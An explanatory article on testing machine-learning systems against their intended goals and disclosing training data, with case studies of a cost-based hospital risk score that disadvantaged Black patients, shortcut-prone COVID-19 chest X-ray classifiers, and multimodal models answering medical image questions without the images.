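# Testing whether AI systems do what was intended, and disclosing the data they were trained on

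## What it means to test against a goal and to disclose data

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from examples. Programmers choose the general form of the program and collect the examples, and a training procedure determines the rest. Spam filters, medical image classifiers and chatbots are all made this way. Nobody writes down the rule such a program follows, so nobody can read it to check whether it is the right one. People who build, buy or regulate these systems instead test the outputs against what the designers wanted, and try to find out what data the systems were trained on.

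### Goal, proxy, measure and use

*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, uses the example of a program that sorts MRI scans of the brain into healthy, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Suppose its developers have a collection of scans that doctors have each labelled with a diagnosis. The program is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, which start out more or less random. It turns a scan into three probabilities, one for each diagnosis. The training procedure computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the labelled diagnosis shrinks, then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. After many rounds, the probabilities mostly match the labels.

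Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way but on a different task. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then adapt them on smaller sets of examples or ratings, which is called fine-tuning.

The intended goal of the scan classifier might be that people with early dementia get a correct diagnosis sooner. Nobody can compute that from a scan, so developers train the program to fit a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. In this case, the proxy is agreement with the doctors' labels. If those doctors tended to miss early cases, a program that fits the proxy perfectly will miss them too. After training, the developers report a measure, perhaps accuracy, the share of test scans that the program classifies correctly. What the program does in use is distinct from the goal,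 the proxy and the measure, since it depends on which patients come in and on whether the doctor using it trusts the output too much or ignores it.

A useless program can still score well. Adel and colleagues point out that people rarely have a brain scan without a reason, so a collection of scans may include far more ill patients than healthy ones. If 90 scans in 100 show disease, a program that answers "disease" every time is 90% accurate, and its recall, the share of ill patients it identifies, is 100%.

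*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a list of 28 checks drawn up at Google, recommends an experiment to test whether a model's test score reflects the results a team cares about. The team gives some users a deliberately worsened model and watches whether those results worsen along with the score. The results are measures such as engagement, user happiness and revenue, which are themselves only stand-ins for what a designer might want.

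The gap between measure and goal is often wider for language models, because the goal is an abstract quality such as "reasoning" or "safety". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare these models. Most of the benchmark articles defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is poor evidence of how the model handles harder numbers.

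Tests meant to measure the same thing can also give different results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models, and finds that safety benchmarks supposedly on the same subject often produce only weakly related rankings. A developer who reports a score on one of them may therefore not be telling readers much about safety.

### Held-out tests, external tests and the test oracle

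A program with millions of parameters can memorise its training examples, so a good score on those examples doesn't show that it can handle new ones. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings such as how much each training step changes the parameters, and keep a test set unused until the end. Testing on this last set, called a held-out test, shows whether the program can handle new examples from the same source.

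An external test uses examples from somewhere else, such as another hospital. Adel and colleagues note that if all the original scans came from people in one region, the program may need adapting before it works on people elsewhere. A held-out test would not reveal this. It also would not reveal a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has nothing to do with the disease, because the held-out scans contain the same feature. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) go further in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, arguing that held-out testing is a way of comparing data sources and training methods and was never meant to estimate how a system will help or harm people.

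Either kind of test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. For the scan classifier, the oracle is the stored diagnosis, and if that diagnosis is wrong, a correct output counts as a failure. An oracle is harder to find for a chatbot, since a question may have many acceptable answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, 17.1% on the judgement of another language model and 13% on human ratings. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, lists identifying oracles as one of its key problems. One reason, according to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), is that many of the properties people want are hard to state formally and often take expert knowledge to judge.

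Ordinary software is easier to test. A payroll program has a specification that states how much tax to deduct from any given salary, so a tester can work out the right output even for an unusual one. Engineers call checking a program against its specification verification, and distinguish it from validation, which checks whether the program solves the user's problem. The developers of the scan classifier can specify the format of its inputs or require 95% accuracy, but they cannot write the rule that leads from a scan to the right diagnosis, which is why they needed the examples.

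Breck and colleagues compare training to compiling, the step that turns a programmer's source code into a working program, but in training the source is "both code and training data". Disclosure belongs next to testing because someone who has the code of a learned program but not its data is missing a large part of the source.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the oracle is sound and the program passes every trial. Let *p* be its chance of failing on any one trial, and let the *n* trials be independent of one another. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean run leaves open at the usual 95% level, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

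*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, an approximation that works well for *n* above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of an operation with no complications so far.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. This figure is an upper bound. The true rate may be zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that.

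How much this matters depends on how rare the feared failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts for testing whether language models produce harmful answers. No failures in 520 leaves an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. Kaur then compares two possible failure rates for a model, one half the other, and computes how likely a clean run is under each. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean run is only about 0.07 times as likely under it as under the lower rate, which is good evidence for the lower one. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean run is weak evidence. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur is partly responding to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur argues that benchmarks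 are informative about common failures, and that a developer can calculate in advance how rare a failure must be before a benchmark stops being informative about it.

This arithmetic assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which a test with no failures can mislead. The test may be too small, since test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed language models process billions a day. Its queries may also differ in kind from those that users send. The 3/*n* rule addresses only the first problem. Three thousand faultless results on scans from one hospital do not bound the failure rate at a hospital with a different scanner, and adding more scans from the first hospital would not change that.

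Jones and colleagues partly address the problem of scale. A query that draws a refusal on one try may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth, so they estimate each query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour instead of recording a single pass or fail. They take the ten highest values in a small test set, fit a line to them on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. When they forecast misuse in 90,000 queries from 900, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method is useful, if rough, but it still requires the two sets to come from the same source.

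A failure rate also gives every failure equal weight. Rostamzadeh and colleagues object to this because mistaking a person for an animal is a different matter from mistaking a cat for a dog. They argue that standard testing gives all examples equal weight too, so the results depend mostly on common cases and barely on rare ones. An average doesn't show how a system performs on corner cases, the unusual inputs on which errors often cluster, and a system that is 99% accurate may have severe faults in the remaining 1%. Breck and colleagues describe how overall accuracy might rise by 1% while accuracy in one country falls by half.

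The other complaints in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' list concern practice. Researchers test for fairness and for robustness to odd inputs, but they do so separately, and these tests are rarely part of a standard development process. Developers also have no standard way to tell outsiders which tests they ran and which the model failed. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose that developers adopt a practice from older branches of engineering, writing test cases for dangerous situations, ranking them by severity and publishing the results.

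### Levels of data transparency

"Transparency" about training data can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to a copy of the files. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort the possibilities into levels, as part of an argument that disclosure laws often demand too little to meet their own aims. Applied to the scan classifier, the levels look like this:

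| Level | What outsiders get | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data: size, sources, processing, whether they include personal or copyrighted material | Do the scans come from one hospital or many? |
| 1b. Supply chain | A description of how the developer obtained the data: collection, consent, licences, vendors, workers | Did the patients consent, and who labelled the scans? |
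| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for any item they submit | Is my scan in there? |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data | If the sample is random and large enough, do the scans represent the patients the program will serve? |
| 2c. Full access | All of the data | What is in there that nobody thought to ask about, and what is missing? |

An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel needs level 2a, and so does a researcher who suspects train–test overlap (test questions in the training data). A statement that the data include "copyrighted books" helps neither of them. Full access to the data would answer both questions, but it would not show whether the patients gave consent, which is a fact about how the data came about. Finding that out requires a level 1b disclosure, which has to be taken on trust.

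Outsiders who can only query a model cannot reliably check its developer's description of the training data, because a model can retain material from that data without ever reproducing it. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether the developer used the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder, because the checker does not know what to look for.

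Disclosing training data cannot replace testing the system, because good data do not guarantee a good program. Developers can start from a balanced collection and still produce a biased classifier, or make up for an unbalanced one by giving extra weight to under-represented patients during training. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased result.

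### What makes data complex

Some data are easy to describe and check. For a table of people's heights and ages, Breck and colleagues suggest writing down common knowledge, such as that an adult is between one and ten feet tall, and having software flag the entries that break the rule. The data used to train most current systems are hard to describe and check this way.

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the training data. Developers often pretrain their models on as much of the internet as they can collect. Web collections contain billions of pages, and a person who read a page a minute without sleeping would get through about half a million in a year.

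The number of dimensions, meaning the separate values that make up a single example, also matters. An MRI scan has around one million voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Software can confirm that each voxel lies in the permitted range, but the scan may still belong to the wrong patient. With many dimensions, information also survives the removal of the column that held it. Adel and colleagues give the example of programs that predict whether a released prisoner will reoffend. If race is deleted from the records, a model can still infer it with high precision, mainly from neighbourhood and address. A developer could truthfully state that the data contain no field for race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model cannot take race into account.

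Large collections also mix sources, which may include public datasets, licensed archives, pages copied from the web, work bought from vendors and text generated by other models. The same passage may appear in several of them, so a developer who leaves out a newspaper's website can still end up with its articles from other sources that copied them.

The last obstacle is that summary statistics do not capture meaning. A count of documents by language and source does not show whether they are accurate or who might object to them. Even the answer to a yes-or-no membership query depends on what counts as the same text. Searching for an exact string misses a paraphrase or a translation, and Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced passages that were not in their training data by combining fragments. In the collection of scans, a report that 4,000 carry the label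 "mild cognitive impairment" can be correct even if two of the contributing clinics draw the line between impairment and ordinary ageing in different places.

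## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

In the 2010s, many American health systems used commercial risk scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes provide help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, in the hope that better-coordinated treatment will prevent emergencies. They are expensive, so hospitals want to fill them with the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

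The algorithm took in a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, along with age and sex but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending is a natural proxy for need, since insurers already record it and sicker people generally use more care, but people who need care don't always get it. Obermeyer and colleagues list obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of the health system among Black patients. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) pointed to socioeconomic status and access to insurance as central causes of racial gaps in spending. In the 2019 study by Obermeyer and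 colleagues, the gap appeared even though every patient had insurance.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. They had each patient's score, insurance claims and electronic health record, so they could compare the score with the patient's later costs and with how ill the patient was.

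They tested for calibration. A score is calibrated across two groups if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With *R* for the score and *Y* for the outcome, this means:

E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, but Black patients had more active chronic conditions. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

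The study also compared laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do. At a given score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, which the study equates with a 7.6% difference in mortality, based on clinical trial data.

Both results can hold because caring for a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than caring for a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

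### Why a held-out test would miss this

A model can predict cost accurately and still misjudge need. In an invented example with an exaggerated gap, doctors spend about $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,000 on patients in group B. The model predicts cost, and the programme has four places.

| Patient | Group | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
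| 1 | A | $6,000 | $5,800 | 3 |
| 2 | A | $6,000 | $6,200 | 3 |
| 3 | B | $6,000 | $5,900 | 6 |
| 4 | B | $6,000 | $6,100 | 6 |
| 5 | A | $4,000 | $3,900 | 2 |
| 6 | A | $4,000 | $4,100 | 2 |
| 7 | B | $4,000 | $3,800 | 4 |
| 8 | B | $4,000 | $4,200 | 4 |

The model is accurate on cost, with every prediction within $200 of the actual figure. It is also well calibrated, because in both groups the average cost at each score equals the prediction. But the four places go to patients 1 to 4, so patients 1 and 2, who have three conditions each, get places while patients 7 and 8, who have four each, do not. Ranking patients by illness would give all four places to group B.

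If doctors spend *s*_A per condition on one group and *s*_B on the other, patients with the same cost *C* have *C*/*s*_A conditions in the first group and *C*/*s*_B in the second. At every score, the group with less spending per condition is sicker, and predicting cost more accurately doesn't change that.

Such a model would pass any test of how well it predicts cost, whether on held-out data or at another hospital with the same spending gap. It did the task defined by its label, unlike an image classifier that relies on a shortcut, so comparing its predictions with actual costs could not reveal the fault.

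Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by testing the score against illness, which was closer to the intended goal than cost, and by doing so separately for each racial group. Testing against illness without separating patients by race might have missed the problem, because cost and illness are highly correlated across all patients taken together. Testing by race but against cost gave reassuring results.

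### What a different label changed

In the study's best-known result, a simulation raised the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation compared White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. It stopped when the patients on either side were equally healthy.

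That figure estimates the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect a new algorithm to reproduce that number. The swaps rely on each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which nobody knows in advance. They also go in only one direction, so a sick White patient below the threshold never gains a place.

The researchers' next experiment is a better guide to what a working algorithm could achieve. They trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table shows what share of all costs and conditions belonged to the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

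| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer who compared these models by how well they find expensive patients would choose the first, which selects the fewest Black patients. The third scores 4.4 percentage points lower on that measure, but the share of Black patients among those it selects is nearly twice as high.

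Doctors did little to correct the original score. The hospital asked them to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%.

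After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients in its national dataset. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, keeping the rest of it the same, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

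### What the authors needed to see

Showing that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients required data on how ill they were. The scores and each patient's race alone could have suggested that it favoured them, since their average score was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for White patients, and they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the group above the automatic threshold. Adding insurance claims would have allowed a check against cost, which the algorithm would have passed.

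The researchers needed health records they could link to individual scores to find the disparity, and they also needed the algorithm's inputs and label to explain it. Researchers rarely get all of this for a commercial product. The team could not publish the patients' records, but it released its code and a synthetic dataset with similar statistical properties, which others have since used.

A datasheet (a structured description of a dataset) that named the label would have given outsiders a clue to the problem, although the label was not secret. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries, an outside group, had already evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one. It measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, the same proxy the company used.

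### Is illness a better label?

UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was the algorithm in the study, said in a statement reported by Government Technology in 2019 that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study found the same. The researchers also accept that cost was a reasonable choice, because care management exists partly to save money. But it saves money mainly by preventing health crises, and it increases spending on services such as primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

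The objection that illness, as hospitals record it, is also a proxy is harder to answer. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable and notes that medical data leave out illness in people who get substandard care or struggle to get any. Milliman (2020), a vendor of risk scores, warned that conditions may never appear in the claims of patients who could not afford to seek treatment. Instrument readings can also be wrong. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen less accurately for some racial groups because of differences in skin.

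Under-recording mostly strengthens the study's main finding. If Black patients' illnesses more often go unrecorded, those patients were sicker than the count of 4.8 conditions suggests, and the true gap was wider. A second measure with its own errors can still expose a bad proxy, as long as those errors did not create the gap. Under-recording is a bigger problem for the remedy, because a model trained on recorded conditions will still rank a patient with undiagnosed diabetes too low.

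Needing help is also different from benefiting from it, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients will gain the most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative among 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others ranked them by how much care management would reduce that risk. When applied to the same patients, the two rankings' top thirds overlapped by only 20.4%. The ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses and practical problems, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a drug.

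Clinics that ranked patients by benefit had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months, where 187.5 were expected. That effect is surprisingly large, given that the programme engaged only about 30% of the patients. Its size needs confirming, because the clinics were not randomised and all but one of the authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. The small overlap between the rankings is a more secure finding, and it suggests that a model which predicted illness perfectly could still send help to the wrong people. The benefit model also uses a proxy, visits avoided, so a patient who feels better but visits just as often counts as no gain.

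### Choice of label since 2019

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a method of looking for this kind of fault before a hospital uses a model. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' data, and estimates how many examples the network needs for each group. If the estimate differs between Black and White patients with the same label, such as "high cost", the label may be picking out different kinds of people in each group. The researchers tested the method on a case whose answer they already knew, using records from 1,024 patients. It flagged the labels for total cost and avoidable cost, and found no significant difference for chronic conditions.

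Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than something it should not predict. In an admissions example, the test showed that the model predicted acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but did not show the same for race. Such a failure is inconclusive, and Coston treats it as a reason to re-examine the whole prediction task. Both AEquity and Coston's test depend on someone having thought of the alternatives, because AEquity can only choose among the available labels and Coston's test requires the tester to specify in advance what the model should not predict.

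Developers who have only a proxy to train on can sometimes get better results by giving the model less information. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used the synthetic data from the 2019 study to train two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 available predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. Regardless of the programme's size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so a model that uses it predicts cost more accurately but is worse at identifying patients who will be ill.

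Care management programmes seem to have changed less than the research has. Sheth and colleagues report that Medicaid programmes still typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital use. The manufacturer in the 2019 study planned to use a better label in a later version of its product, but one company's revision would not change what the industry usually does.

Systems that set payments to insurers also still use cost as the label, which is easier to defend there because their purpose is to predict spending. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) built a model called Franklin for Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people over 65. Franklin predicts cost much more accurately than the current formula. It places 15.8% of Black patients in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, compared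 with 10.1% under the current formula. The share who were actually in the lowest tenth of spending was 16.0%. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that minority patients are known to have lower spending at similar levels of clinical risk, and that greater accuracy may not improve their care.

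## Chest X-ray classifiers that passed their tests for the wrong reason

The hospital risk score accurately predicted a badly chosen label. An image classifier can go wrong even when the label is sound, because something other than the disease may distinguish the images of sick patients from those of healthy ones. In 2020, researchers trained many classifiers to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, partly to help places short of laboratory tests, and reported high performance. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built classifiers in the same way and concluded that most of the classifiers' performance came from shortcuts of this kind (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

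### Where the images came from

Many of the published classifiers were trained on two collections of X-rays, one only from COVID-19 patients and one only from people without the disease. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement in their first dataset, which combined 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 positive X-rays that an online repository had gathered from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as lettering or cropping, therefore predicted the label.

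The positive and negative images in the second dataset were meant to be better matched. Its 96,270 negative images came from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its 1,596 positive images came from the same regional hospital system. The match was still imperfect, since the positive images came from several hospitals and a different period.

The researchers trained neural networks on each dataset, then tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from the other dataset (the external test).

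### The area under the curve

Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the brain scans that mostly showed disease, since always answering "negative" would score about 99.6% on the first dataset. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The classifier gives each image a score, and whoever uses it picks a threshold above which an image counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half:

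AUC = P(*S*₊ > *S*₋) + ½ P(*S*₊ = *S*₋)

Here *S*₊ is the sick patient's score and *S*₋ the healthy patient's. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

The classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the two datasets had average AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images. On external images, the averages fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the classifiers lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

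A classifier that uses no information about the lungs can produce this pattern. Suppose a dataset has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and hospital A, which prints an "A" in the corner of its X-rays, supplied 98 of the sick patients and 2 of the healthy ones. The classifier gives a score of 1 to any image with an "A" and 0 to the rest. In a held-out test with the same proportions, a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one with probability 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96, and the two tie with probability 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.04. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.96 + 0.02 = 0.98. At another hospital that prints an "A" on every image, all patients tie and the AUC is 0.5.

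A similar problem appeared in an earlier pneumonia study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech et al., 2018). A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that pooled both, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual systems. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the other, so recognizing which system an X-ray came from could help predict pneumonia. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. Anyone who knows which hospital each image came from can run this check.

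Performance can drop on external images for other reasons, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Simpler networks did no better on those images, so model complexity did not explain the drop. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently. One drew on images from scientific papers, which tend to show visible disease, while the other relied on positive laboratory tests, which patients with clear lungs may also have. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the performance gap remained.

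### Finding the shortcuts

To see what the classifiers were using, the researchers first made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, starts from a reference image *x*′ and blends it gradually into the image *x* that it is meant to explain. Along the way it records how sensitive the classifier's output *f* is to each pixel *i*, and multiplies this by how much the pixel changed:

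*φᵢ*(*x*) = E[(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ*]

The average runs over many reference images, in this case COVID-negative X-rays, and over blending levels *α* between 0 and 1.

Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

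For the second method, which generated altered images, the researchers trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. Two more networks were trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which pushed the first two to make convincing changes. Training also penalized any difference between an original image and the same image converted one way and then back, so that the networks changed little beyond what distinguished the two classes. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the borders of the image.

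These changes show how the two groups of images differ, but a classifier might ignore some of the differences, so the researchers ran the altered images through their classifiers. The classifiers reliably assigned them to the new class. The changes therefore included most of what the classifiers used, but the test could not separate the effect of cloudy lungs from the effect of a marker.

Editing one feature at a time could show how much that feature affected the classifier's output. When the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the estimated chance of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so other features must also have led the classifier to call it positive. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size,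 and at most four of them had a larger effect than the marker. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, raised the estimated chance from about 1 in 76,000 to nearly 1%.

### Same training, different models

According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models because training involves randomness, so the same instructions can produce a different classifier on each run. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. When those models behave differently elsewhere, the developer can't use a held-out test to choose between them.

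A model with two parameters can show how this happens. Let the score be *w*₁ × *lung* + *w*₂ × *marker*, where *lung* is 1 if the lungs are cloudy and *marker* is 1 if the image has a certain letter in the corner. In the training data, every sick patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. Any weights with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 then give every sick patient a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0. Training starts from random weights and changes both by the same amount, because the two inputs are always equal. A run that starts at (0.3, 0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4), and one that starts at (0.1, 0.5) ends at (0.3, 0.7). Both models are perfect on held-out images. For a patient with clear lungs whose image has the letter, the first model returns 0.4 and the second returns 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the second classifies the patient as sick.

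The starting weights depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that the developer gives the software. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices like this one. The models in each set performed equally well on held-out data, but in every field their results differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check for a particular behaviour.

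The COVID-19 classifiers show a similar spread. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of their AUC was 0.003 and 0.006 on held-out images from the two datasets, but 0.04 and 0.05 on external images. The seed may not explain all of this spread, because DeGrave and colleagues also redrew the split between training and test images for each run. Whatever the cause, two runs with nearly the same AUC on held-out images could perform very differently at another hospital.

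D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the shortcut does help on held-out data. Doctors sometimes draw in surgical ink around skin lesions that worry them, and one classifier learned to rely on the ink. The ink may carry information from the doctor's examination that is missing from the photograph, so the best-scoring model will use it whatever random seed is used in training. The remedy is to change the data. When a training procedure is only underspecified, a sound model may score as well as a faulty one, and the developer could identify the sound one with the right stress test. A pass applies only to the model tested, so a retrained copy needs testing again.

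The paper describes several types of stress test. A stratified test compares groups within the test data, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with Black and White patients. A shifted test changes the test data as a whole, for instance by using images from a different instrument. A contrastive test alters a single input and checks how the output changes, as in the experiment with the swapped markers.

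### Multimodal models without the image

Doctors and patients can now ask questions about medical images using multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. This allows another kind of shortcut, because the wording of a question may give away its answer.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with one or more images. The questions came from two benchmarks named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. In one test, the researchers removed the images. In another, they removed the images from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text. They also replaced each image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

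| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA, with images | 86.6 | 84.8 | 69.9 |
| JAMA, images removed | 82.9 | 74.9 | 68.9 |
| NEJM, with images | 80.9 | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| NEJM, images removed | 67.6 | 65.0 | 37.3 |
| 175 questions that need the image, with images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 46.3 |
| The same 175, images removed | 37.7 | 37.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 questions, original image | 83.3 | 80.8 | 36.7 |
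| The same 40, image replaced | 51.7 | 47.5 | 41.7 |

The small drop on JAMA mostly reflects the benchmark, since the case descriptions often contain enough information for a diagnosis. The 175 questions are more revealing, because GPT-5 scored 37.7% without images, when guessing among five options would give 20%. The list of options seems to have helped. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 may have memorised published questions, or the original options may have contained clues to the answer. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want but is scored as failure on the benchmark.

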